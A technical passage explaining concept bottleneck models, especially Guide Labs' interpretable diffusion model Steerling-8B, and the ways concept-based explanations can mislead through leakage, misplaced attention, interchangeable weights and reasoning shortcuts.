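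Otherwise the unnamed units can undo an edit, as a residual can in an image model. For example, if they also encode "sport", a news-writing model may continue a football story after a user switches off that concept.

Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models, a 2025 design by Sun and others, address the same problem with adversarial training. Gao and colleagues describe the design as a hybrid, with an unsupervised pathway alongside the concepts and training that removes concept information from that pathway. In this kind of training, a detector learns to recognise the concept from the unnamed units, while the rest of the model learns to make the detector fail. This can remove traces of a concept that a purely geometric penalty, such as one based on right angles, misses. But if one detector fails, a better one might still succeed. And even if the unnamed units held nothing about "sport", they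 could still determine most of the words in the story.

The concept sets for this design were small. Sun and others used ChatGPT to define a separate set for each dataset, with categories such as world, sport, business and technology for news articles. Madsen and colleagues consider such sets far too narrow for a model trained on web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

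Guide Labs therefore built its own concept library with a system called Atlas. The process has three stages.

1. Atlas split 6.6 million sample documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code). A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, attached 10 to 15 short tags to each chunk. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
2. A clustering program sorted the distinct tags into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. Atlas discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates until just over 33,000 concepts remained.
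3. A smaller network, the annotator, learned from 2.3 million chunks to recognise the concepts and then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

The annotator's final list has 33,732 concept labels. About 126 cover tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment, and the rest are subjects. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts because the list follows the composition of the training text.

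A language-model judge scored how relevant each label was to its chunk, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.62 for the original tags, 3.50 for the merged concepts, and 2.94 for the annotator's labels on chunks it had not trained on. The annotator, whose labels scored lowest, produces the labels that supervise the language model. Madsen and colleagues count any score of 2 or more as a success, meaning the concept is at least minimally present. They found that people gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the judge did on small matched samples.

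They also tested whether people understand the names. Nine annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in a concept's chunks. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and called the words incoherent in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written the names. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names by other people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. The names therefore describe their word lists well. The study didn't test whether the annotator puts each label on the right passages, or whether a unit in the trained language model responds to the idea in its name.

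### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It fills in a block of 64 masked positions over many steps, in any order, before starting the next block. Madsen and colleagues preferred this to writing one token at a time because a concept usually spans several tokens.

For each position, the backbone produces a vector h, the hidden state. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a weight matrix W, called the output head, to get a logit for every token. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

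h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ is the sum over the 33,732 known concepts, each with an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector Kᵢ. û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model forms by itself during training. The residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, is the part of h that the two sums leave out. To save memory, the model builds all the unknown vectors from 256 shared ones, so they have far fewer independent directions than there are unknown concepts.

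The output head is linear, so the logit of any token y splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and the output weights for the token "lease" are (1.5, −1). With invented values, the calculation could be:

| Part | Activation | Vector | Contribution to "lease" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: tenant-landlord legal relations | 0.9 | (2, 0) | 2.70 |
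| Known: software installation | 0.1 | (0, 1) | −0.10 |
| One unknown concept | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.25 |
| Residual | – | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.40 |
| Total | | | 3.25 |

If a user sets the first activation to 0 and holds everything else fixed, the logit falls by exactly 2.70. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position. An explanation for a chunk adds up each concept's contributions over the chunk's tokens.

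The residual is defined as what remains of h after subtracting the other two parts, so the three parts always add up to h exactly. During ordinary use, the output head therefore gives the same logits as if it were applied to h directly. The equation would also hold with random vectors and arbitrary names, so its exactness is no evidence that a name is right or that the named concepts matter. Both depend on what training puts into each part.

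Steerling-8B can also list chunks of training text related to its output. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes these chunks as the training data that "drove the output". Madsen and colleagues claim only that the chunks are similar to the output in the model's representation, and they don't estimate whether the chunks influenced the output.

### Four losses, and when the true labels step in

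The language-modelling loss is the usual one. It penalises wrong predictions for masked tokens, computed from h̄. The three others shape the concept layer.

The concept loss has to work with labels that say a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not where. The model combines a concept's activations over the masked tokens of the chunk into one probability,

P = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

and compares it with the label. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93, so one strong activation is enough. Weak activations add up as well. A value of 0.02 on each of 100 tokens gives 0.87, so the loss discourages a unit from being faintly active everywhere. The annotator records only the concepts it found, but the formula treats every other concept as absent. If the annotator overlooks a passage about landlords, the loss pushes the tenancy unit down on that passage.

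The reconstruction loss trains the unknown units to supply what the true known concepts leave out. It is the squared distance between û and h − k̂*, where k̂* is the known sum computed from the true labels. The independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û, to stop the unknown units from repeating what the known ones express. Both losses adjust only the unknown units. Covariance measures only linear relationships, so k̂ and û can still share information, as the uncorrelated axes in concept whitening did.

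Madsen and colleagues also feed true labels into the model during training, partly to prevent leakage. Training replaces the predicted sum k̂ with k̂* with a certain probability, whereas independent training of an image bottleneck always uses the true labels. The probability starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 during pretraining, the first run on 1.2 trillion tokens. Training also replaces û with its target on a similar schedule. The two substitutes add up to h, so at the start, when both replacements always happen, the concept layer doesn't restrict the output. It begins to do so as the model uses its own predictions more often. By the end of mid-training, a second run on 150 billion tokens, the model uses only its own activations. From then on, the language-modelling loss can shape the concept activations directly, as in joint training of image models.

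### What 0.876 measures

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction passes through the concept layer with a figure they call concept contribution:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The combined share of the known and unknown concepts was 0.876 after mid-training. In the toy example, the known concepts contribute 2.60, the unknown one 0.25 and the residual 0.40, so the combined share is 2.85/3.25, or 0.88. Swapping the known and unknown contributions would give the same result, so the share that comes from the 33,732 named concepts could be large or small. The same is true of the "over 84%" in the release announcement, where Guide Labs says that the model mostly relies on concepts, "both supervised or discovered". The reconstruction loss could also produce a high combined share if the named concepts contributed very little, because it trains the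 unknown units to make up the difference.

The absolute values can be misleading too. If the known part contributed +5, the unknown part −5 and the residual +1, the concept contribution would be 10/11, or 0.91, but the logit would equal the residual's contribution. The independence loss discourages this kind of cancellation but doesn't rule it out.

The paper also reports a concept loss of 0.002 on held-out text, averaged over all 33,732 known concepts. This figure is hard to interpret because the annotator assigned only about eight concepts to each held-out chunk, so nearly every correct answer is "absent". A layer that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. The AUC of 96.2% that Guide Labs reports for detecting known concepts is better evidence that the units respond to the text, although a high AUC is still compatible with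 many false alarms when a concept is rare.

Madsen and colleagues also tested the vectors of a random sample of the known concepts. They found the tokens whose logits each vector raises most, and a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well those tokens matched the concept's name and description. The average was 3.77. No pretraining loss directly trained the vectors to produce such matches, so the score is reasonable evidence that many of them raise the logits of suitable words. It doesn't measure how often the model activates the vectors in the right places.

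### Why the residual stayed

The first published version of the design had no residual. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) passed only k̂ + û to the output head and wrote that every prediction must go through concepts. Steerling-8B includes a residual. Removing it would make the concept contribution 1 by construction, but Madsen and colleagues found that the loss of capability was large enough to justify keeping the residual.

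The release announcement seems to conflict with this result, since it reports that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results may be compatible, because Guide Labs removed the residual from a finished model already trained to handle its random removal, whereas the paper's design choices rest on small test runs with about a billion parameters. Removing the residual could also have a larger effect on other text, and one would expect the residual to matter most for tokens that need exact facts or unusual wording.

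### Benchmark scores

Madsen and colleagues compared the mid-trained Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B had an average accuracy of 51.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for the other six models. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the two mathematics benchmarks separated from the five that test common sense, science and general knowledge.

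| Model | All seven | Five general benchmarks | Two mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 | 26.2 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 | 11.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 | 35.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 | 50.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 | 43.3 |

Steerling-8B beat two of the models overall, but only because of its mathematics scores. It had the lowest average on the general benchmarks. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.4% during mid-training, when Guide Labs added a large amount of mathematical text. The comparison leaves out programming, where Steerling-8B solved 8.5% of the problems on one benchmark and 11.0% on another.

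The gap widened after instruction tuning, which trains a text-continuation model to answer requests. On six benchmarks, the tuned Steerling-8B averaged 33.6%, about a quarter lower than the 45.4% average of five tuned peers.

These results don't show how much the concept layer itself hurts performance, because the models also differ in their training text, amount of computation and basic design. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses had other causes. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak during pretraining, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to a schedule that hid too much of the text. Measuring the layer's effect requires pairs of models that differ only in whether they have the layer.

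### Does the cost grow with scale?

Ismail and colleagues trained such pairs at three sizes, for diffusion models and for ordinary autoregressive ones, which write left to right. The accuracy curves of each pair nearly overlapped, and they described interpretability as a "fixed tax", a small constant cost that doesn't grow with the model. Madsen and colleagues tested this with more runs, on models of 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They fitted the lowest loss reachable with an amount of computation C by a power law,

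L(C) = a · C^α

where a more negative α means that the loss falls faster. For diffusion models, α was −0.053 without the concept layer and −0.072 with it. For autoregressive models, it was −0.060 and −0.070. On these fits, ten times as much computation lowers the loss of a diffusion model by about 12% without the layer and 15% with it.

So the concept layer's penalty shrank over the tested range, which is good evidence that it doesn't grow with model size, though not that it is fixed. Madsen and colleagues think the small models exaggerate this shrinkage. The concept library has the same size in every model, and the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest and 4% in Steerling-8B. A model whose parameters are mostly concept vectors has a high loss for its size, and part of the steeper slope comes from this handicap fading as the backbone grows. If the library stayed the same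 size, the layer's share would fall below 1% in the largest current models, but Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts.

The computing budgets that Madsen and colleagues list for their paired runs range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50, although they describe their experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, nearly 250 times the largest of those budgets, and has no matching model without a concept layer. Any estimate of how much the layer reduces performance at that size is therefore an extrapolation.

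A straight power law fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.25 for Steerling-8B. A more flexible formula, which includes a minimum loss that no amount of computation can get below, predicted 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, so both predictions were too optimistic, though the flexible formula came close for such a long extrapolation.

Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves with scale, because all four of their measures improved as the small models were scaled up. They fitted each measure in two ways, first against total computation and then against model size and amount of text separately. The second method explained more of the variation. For the independence loss, where lower is better, Steerling-8B scored 1.55. This is better than the 2.16 predicted by the first method, which is the comparison Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but 2.5 times the 0.62 predicted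 by the second. The second method also predicts that the concept contribution of diffusion models levels off at about 0.86, so more computation alone would leave the residual with roughly a seventh of the total.

### Steering towards a concept

A model built around named concepts should respond when somebody turns one up. To steer Steerling-8B, Guide Labs scales the concept's vector to length 1, giving a direction e, and adds a multiple γe to the hidden states at the masked positions, in every layer from a chosen one upwards. The strength differs by concept:

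γ = τ / max_y (e · W_y)

The denominator is the largest amount by which the direction can raise any token's logit, so the same τ has a comparable effect for every concept. If the tenancy direction raises the logit of "lease" by 1.5 and no other token's logit by more, τ = 6 gives γ = 4. This intervention acts on the backbone below the concept layer, whereas a test-time intervention in an image model replaces a concept value.

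Turning a concept down needs more care, because subtracting its direction lowers the logits of related tokens but raises those of tokens that point the opposite way. For a concept about publishing, plain subtraction made unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. Guide Labs therefore subtracts only from the logits of tokens that the concept favours, and also pushes the hidden states away from the concept.

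Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language-model judge gave each generated text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
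| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but it made the text worse, and prompting had the better combined score. After mid-training, steering only matched what prompting had achieved on the earlier model, and prompting would probably have improved too. Steering may still be useful when a user can't rely on the prompt, for example because someone else controls it.

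The pretrained model also failed to activate about a third of the less frequent concepts at any steering strength, which the averages hide. Madsen and colleagues explain that pretraining had not included injected concept vectors, so the model had no way to respond to them.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a larger test from the time of the release, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts per concept. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The harmonic mean of the two steered scores was 0.997. The test did not compare steering with prompting, and the judge was a model from Mistral, which also made the model that wrote the concept names.

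### What mid-training fixed

Guide Labs added four short steering phases to mid-training. In these phases, it injected a concept vector at tokens that express the concept and added two more losses. One rewarded the model for activating that concept's unit, and the other for giving more probability to words typical of the concept. A judge looking for a concept will probably notice its typical words, so the second loss may raise the concept score without making the text say much more about the subject.

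Madsen and colleagues ran a short version of mid-training with and without the steering phases. The concept score was 1.244 with them and 1.208 without, so most of the improvement over the pretrained model's 1.072 came from the rest of mid-training. The steering phases raised quality more, from 0.989 to 1.139, and benchmark scores hardly changed. These are averages over all tested concepts, so they don't show how many of the rarer concepts now respond to steering.

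The other problem was entanglement between the known and unknown parts. The independence loss stayed low until the final third of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. If the unknown units also encode tenancy, an explanation divides its effect between a named concept and unnamed ones, and turning down the named concept leaves the copy in the unknown units. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two schedules reaching their hardest settings at the same time, one hiding most of the text and the other withdrawing the true labels. Their small test runs had not shown the problem, so small models may be an unreliable guide to a large model's interpretability.

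For mid-training they went back to hiding varied amounts of text and added a second penalty, on dependence between the residual and the known concepts. They also dropped the residual from the sum more often during training, at a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1. The results were as follows:

| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
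| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between vectors and names (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Mid-training reduced the entanglement by about a fifth, but instruction tuning made it worse than before, even though the independence penalty was still in place. Madsen and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that an assistant's answer often involves different concepts from the question, which makes concepts harder to predict than in ordinary text, where neighbouring passages tend to share them. The concept contribution also rose to its highest value, so the tuned model, which people would use as an assistant, passes more of its prediction through the concept layer but separates named from unnamed concepts less clearly.

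All of these figures come from Guide Labs, which built the model, chose the measures and ran the tests. Outside researchers can repeat some of the work because the company has released the weights. Comparing Steerling-8B with other designs is harder because, as Shani points out, the field has no shared benchmark for concept-based language models.

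## Do the named concepts carry the information the model uses?

Steerling-8B's logits split exactly into contributions from its concepts, and so do the species scores of a bottleneck with a linear label predictor. But a birdwatcher who reads the explanation "oystercatcher, because the bill is red" takes more from it than a sum. She concludes that the model detected a red bill and that it treats red bills as evidence for oystercatchers. That conclusion rests on five premises:

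- The answer depends on the input only through the concept values.
- Each value predicts its concept.
- Each value carries no information beyond its concept.
- Each value responds to the concept itself, and not to something that usually accompanies it.
- The label predictor combines the values in the way their names suggest.

A strict bottleneck model predicts only from its concept values, so the prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck", which is why Koh and colleagues chose the name. Residuals and other side channels remove that guarantee. Concept accuracy measures how well the values predict their named concepts. It is usually high for models trained on human labels and often low for models trained on machine labels.

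Ordinary training does nothing to stop a concept's value from carrying other information, as Almudévar and colleagues pointed out. Margeloiu demonstrated this with knee X-ray models that had a single concept each, so the whole bottleneck was one number. A predictor that received the concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept. The joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. One rating of one part of the knee can't predict the grade that well, so the joint models must have used the number to pass on their own estimate of the grade. The sequential and independent models did about as badly as the predictor with the true value.

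### Units that respond to the wrong part of a photograph

A concept unit can be accurate and free of leakage and still respond to the wrong feature. Suppose the training birds with black wings are exactly the ones with black breasts. A "black wings" unit that responds only to the breast then has 100% concept accuracy on these birds, and it has no leakage because its value always equals the true value. The mistake becomes visible only when a bird has one feature without the other, or when somebody alters the photograph.

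Sinha and Zhang point out that training a bottleneck does not tie a concept to a particular region of the image. To find out which regions matter, Margeloiu used saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how strongly an output depends on it. The main method, Integrated Gradients, gradually changes a baseline image, here random noise, into the real photograph and adds up how much each pixel's change affects the output.

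The saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird for both a jointly trained model and an independently trained one. For "leg colour", three saliency methods all failed to highlight the leg. Both models had predicted the concept correctly on all the photographs, so wrong predictions don't explain the maps. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found similar problems with independent, sequential and joint models on photographs of sparrows. Concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps, even when they described different parts of the bird, and the models could make predictions about parts that weren't visible.

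Saliency maps are weak evidence by themselves. These results are pictures of individual examples without a score, and Margeloiu suspected that existing saliency methods might be badly suited to concept units. Changing the photograph and measuring how the concept prediction responds is more convincing.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* tests whether a concept's prediction depends on the relevant part of the image by blacking out parts of the image. If a unit detects the colour of the tail, hiding the tail should change its output a lot, and hiding the bill should hardly change it. The table shows the average change in a concept's predicted probability. The synthetic images contain triangles and squares at fixed locations, and each concept describes the shape at one location. The COCO images show everyday scenes, and their concepts are ten kinds of object.

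| Images | Model | Concept's own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic | Concept embeddings | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB birds | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB birds | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB birds | Concept embeddings | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embeddings | 0.024 | 0.020 |

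On the bird images, hiding the part a concept describes changed the model's concept predictions barely more than hiding an unrelated part. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a tail that the researchers had blacked out, presumably from the body or head. Small changes are partly to be expected, because most of the 112 concepts are absent from any one bird and stay absent when a part is hidden. But that doesn't explain why hiding an unrelated part had almost as much effect.

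The class-level bird labels encourage this behaviour. A crow with its tail behind a branch is still labelled as having a black tail, so the training loss rewards a model that infers the tail colour from the rest of the bird. A birdwatcher might make the same inference, but she would know that she hadn't seen the tail. Someone who reads "tail is black, 98%" in the model's explanation can't tell whether the tail was visible or inferred.

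The paper presents concept embeddings as a promising remedy because they did better on a second test, described below. But they did worse than the ordinary bottleneck in the masking test on synthetic images. Hiding an unrelated shape changed a concept embedding model's prediction nearly as much as hiding the right one, while the ordinary bottleneck's prediction clearly depended more on the right shape.

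The second test searches for the pixel changes outside a concept's region that most alter that concept's prediction. It used the synthetic images, in which the shapes at different locations are independent, so a model gains nothing by using one shape to predict another. All the models had perfect concept accuracy, but these changes moved the predictions by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Concept embeddings reduced the figure from 1.00 to 0.72. Depth made more difference than the number of weights. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on altered images were also tried, but none brought the figure below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy. The test shows that distant pixels *can* change a concept's prediction, but not that they do so in ordinary photographs, since carefully chosen pixel changes can fool most image networks.

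Another test used only unaltered images. For each concept, it measured the largest difference between the model's predictions across images where the concept had the same true value. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the predictions more consistent. When the model was trained on half of the available combinations, the difference was 0.06 on the synthetic images and 0.14 on the birds and COCO.

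Variety matters because correlated concepts can stand in for each other, and the paper includes a theorem about this. Suppose the model knows some concepts perfectly, and s of their possible values are clues to whether the tail is black. Each clue is right with probability at least 1 − α and occurs in at least a share β of the photographs. Then a predictor that never uses the tail can have an error of at most

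α + (1 − β)ˢ

where the last term is the chance that no clue applies. With α = 0.02, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the error is at most 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, so the "tail" unit could be right 95% of the time without any information from the tail itself. Multiplying the shares in this way assumes that the clues occur independently. Bird features don't, so the exact number wouldn't hold for real birds, but the mechanism would. The doubling of concept errors on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds changed between training and testing, fits the same picture.

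### Different weights, same answers

Even if every concept value is correct for the right reason, the label predictor may use it in an unexpected way. In the toy classifier for crows, oystercatchers and terns, the concepts "bill is red" and "belly is white" are both false for crows and both true for the other two species. Moving all the weight from the bill concept to the belly concept therefore changes none of the training predictions.

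| Species | Original weights (wing, bill, belly) | Alternative weights (wing, bill, belly) |
|---|---|---|
| Crow | +2, −2, −2 | +2, 0, −4 |
| Oystercatcher | +1, +1, +1 | +1, 0, +2 |
| Common tern | −3, +2, +2 | −3, 0, +4 |

With true concept values, both sets of weights give every species the same total on every training bird. Now suppose the input is a black oystercatcher, which is black all over with a red bill, so its concept values are 1, 1 and 0. The original weights give the oystercatcher 2 points, the crow 0 and the tern −1, so the model correctly predicts an oystercatcher. The alternative weights give the crow 2 points, the oystercatcher 1 and the tern −3, so the model predicts a crow. The concept values are correct in both cases, but the second model ignores the bill, and the training data gave no way to tell which set of weights was better.

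Margeloiu calculated how important each concept was to each species in different models trained on the bird dataset, then compared the models using R², the share of the variation in one set of importances that another accounts for. The reference was a label predictor that was trained on the true concepts and received them at test time. R² was 0.47 between the reference and a sequential model, and 0.24 between the reference and a joint model. It was only 0.07 between the sequential and joint models, so their concept importances were nearly unrelated even though their accuracy was similar.

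Margeloiu takes this as evidence that the models don't use their concepts as intended. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because 112 concepts are more than enough to distinguish 200 species, so several different weightings can be equally sensible. But then an explanation depends partly on which weighting training happened to produce.

The Rashomon set is the set of models that are about equally accurate. Feng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, produce several members of this set in a single training run. They attach small trainable modules to a shared network and add a training term that favors differences between the resulting bottleneck models' concepts. The models are equally accurate and more varied than those from other methods.

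The training term pushes the models to differ, so the result shows that equally accurate alternatives exist but doesn't measure how much two ordinary runs would differ. Feng and colleagues treat the variety as useful because a developer can choose the model whose reasoning an expert finds most plausible, or have the system decline to answer when the models disagree. But a model's high accuracy is no reason to think that the concepts listed in its explanation are the only ones that could have led to the answer.

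### Sums that come out right with the wrong digits

Without human labels to keep concept values close to their names, the concepts can change meaning. Researchers have studied this mostly in neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network reads concepts from the input and fixed logical rules written by people compute the answer from them. These models usually train on the answers alone. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of reading the concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true one.

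Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a small example with handwritten digits from 0 to 4. A network reads each image as a number, and the rule adds the two numbers. The training data contain only four kinds of pair, with the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The sums with 0 fix the readings of 0 and 1. The other two leave three possibilities:

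| Digit in the image | True reading | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Shortcut A swaps 2 and 3, and reads 4 as 3. It computes 2 + 3 as 3 + 2 = 5 and 2 + 4 as 3 + 3 = 6, so it gets every training sum right. Shortcut B computes the same sums as 4 + 1 and 4 + 2, which are also right. More training on the same kinds of pair would not correct either shortcut. They give different answers for a new pair such as 3 + 4, which shortcut A computes as 5 and shortcut B as 3.

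Because the rules contain names, people are likely to miss that a network may use the symbols differently. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) note in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that a symbol in ordinary logic programming means what its name says, so programmers expect the same when a neural network is involved. But if someone defines ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right in an addition task, the network may well use the left symbols for the right digit and vice versa, since the sum is the same.

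Suppose a self-driving car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and its network learns to output "red light" for both. The car still makes the correct decision on every training example. But if engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will also ignore pedestrians.

### What rules the shortcuts out

In the digit example, each of several changes leaves only the true reading:

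- **Another kind of pair.** Adding 2 + 2 = 4 to the training data means that the reading of 2, doubled, must be 4. That fixes 2, and the existing sums then fix 3 and 4.
- **Concept labels.** Labelling images of a single digit, the 2, has the same effect.
- **A second task.** Suppose the model must also predict products. Shortcut A computes 2 × 4 as 3 × 3 = 9, and shortcut B computes 2 × 3 as 4 × 1 = 4, so both fail.
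- **One reading per digit.** Shortcut A reads both 2 and 4 as 3, and shortcut B reads both 1 and 3 as 1. Requiring different digits to have different readings excludes both. One way to encourage this is to train the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which is harder if two digits share a reading.

The last remedy doesn't always work. Takemura and colleagues give another example with the digits 0 to 3 and only the sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight readings satisfy these sums while keeping all four digits distinct, including one that simply swaps 1 and 2. Labelling the digit 1 still leaves two, because 0 and 3 can trade places. (Takemura and colleagues say that it leaves four, which would be correct if two digits could share a reading.)

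The example also assumes that one network reads each image separately. A network that read both images together could output any two numbers with the right sum, such as 1 and 4 for a 2 and a 3. Marconato and colleagues trained three neuro-symbolic systems on sums of every possible pair of digits, repeating the training until each system had 30 nearly perfect runs. Between 83% and 100% of those runs had learned a shortcut. When the systems had to read each digit separately, no run did.

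They also give a general condition. Let g stand for the true concepts of an input, β for the rule that turns concepts into an answer, and α for a possible way of misreading the concepts. A misreading survives training if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the training data. The model is safe from shortcuts of this kind only if the true reading is the one α that passes. The condition shows why it matters which rule the model uses, which combinations of concepts it sees, and which readings its architecture and training loss allow. It also explains why complete data can fail to help. If the answer is whether an odd number of three yes-or-no concepts are true, then flipping any two concepts never changes the answer, even when the training data include every combination.

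In harder tests, shortcuts were common. One test used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The three systems had F1 scores between 85% and 99% for the sums but below 1% for the digits. No remedy worked on its own for any system, but some combinations raised the digit score above 95% in two of them. Training on sums and products together was the most reliable approach. On a task with three kinds of pair, all three systems scored about 0% on the digits when they learned only sums, and at least 98% when they learned both.

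The same problem appeared in photographs taken from real cars, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Without concept labels, the system that Marconato and colleagues tested scored 71.4% on the actions and 39.4% on the concepts. With labels, it scored 68.2% and 60.5%. Anyone choosing between the two versions by their action scores would therefore have picked the one that was much worse at predicting the concepts.

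Checking a rule for shortcuts in advance is difficult. Takemura and colleagues prove that checking whether any two concept values can be swapped is not enough, since three or more values can trade places in a cycle. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Takemura and colleagues also provide a program that searches for alternative readings and suggests extra rules to remove them, but it needs explicit rules.

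### When the label predictor also has to learn

The label predictor in a concept bottleneck model learns its rule from data instead of using one written by people. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that this allows more shortcuts, because a wrong reading of the concepts and a wrong rule can together still give the right label.

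In one example, the task is to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A model could code each even digit as 0 and each odd digit as 1, then subtract the second code from the first. That gives 0, 0 and 1, the right answers for the three kinds of pair. An even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, a value that never came up in training, so the model has not learned which answer it stands for.

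The table gives final-answer F1 scores for bottleneck models trained on this task with and without concept labels. In some versions, the label predictor was also trained directly on true digits and their answers.

| Concept labels | Label predictor also trained on true digits | Familiar kinds of pair | Even digit, then odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
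| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The third row matters most for ordinary bottleneck models, which do get concept labels. Labeling every digit did not make the answers right on the new kind of pair, because correct concepts don't determine how the label predictor handles a combination missing from its training data. The toy classifier has the same weakness with the black oystercatcher. Bortolotti and colleagues add that if two concepts are strongly correlated, the label predictor can use either one, whatever the intended rule is.

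They prove that a model's concepts and rule must have their intended meaning under four conditions:

- The input always reveals the true concepts.
- The true concepts always determine the answer.
- No alternative combination of concept reading and rule fits all the training data.
- The label predictor can't become more confident by mixing two different sets of concept values.

Under certain conditions, including that the input reveals every concept and that the concepts determine the answer, a model that fits the training data as well as possible has the right concepts and the right rule, apart from differences such as the order of the concepts. Photographs of birds don't meet these two conditions, because the tail is sometimes hidden and the concept set is incomplete.

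The results of experiments without concept labels mostly agreed with the theory. When the task was to add two digits, with every pair available, there was no shortcut, and a bottleneck model scored 0.99 on the concepts. When the task was only to tell whether the sum was odd, the model still scored 0.90 on the answer but 0.09 on the concepts. Adding a reconstruction penalty, or a term that spreads predictions evenly over the concept values, did not help. Training the model to give altered copies of the same image similar values stopped it from merging different digits into one concept, but the concepts still did not match the digits they were meant to represent.

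### Training the values that people read

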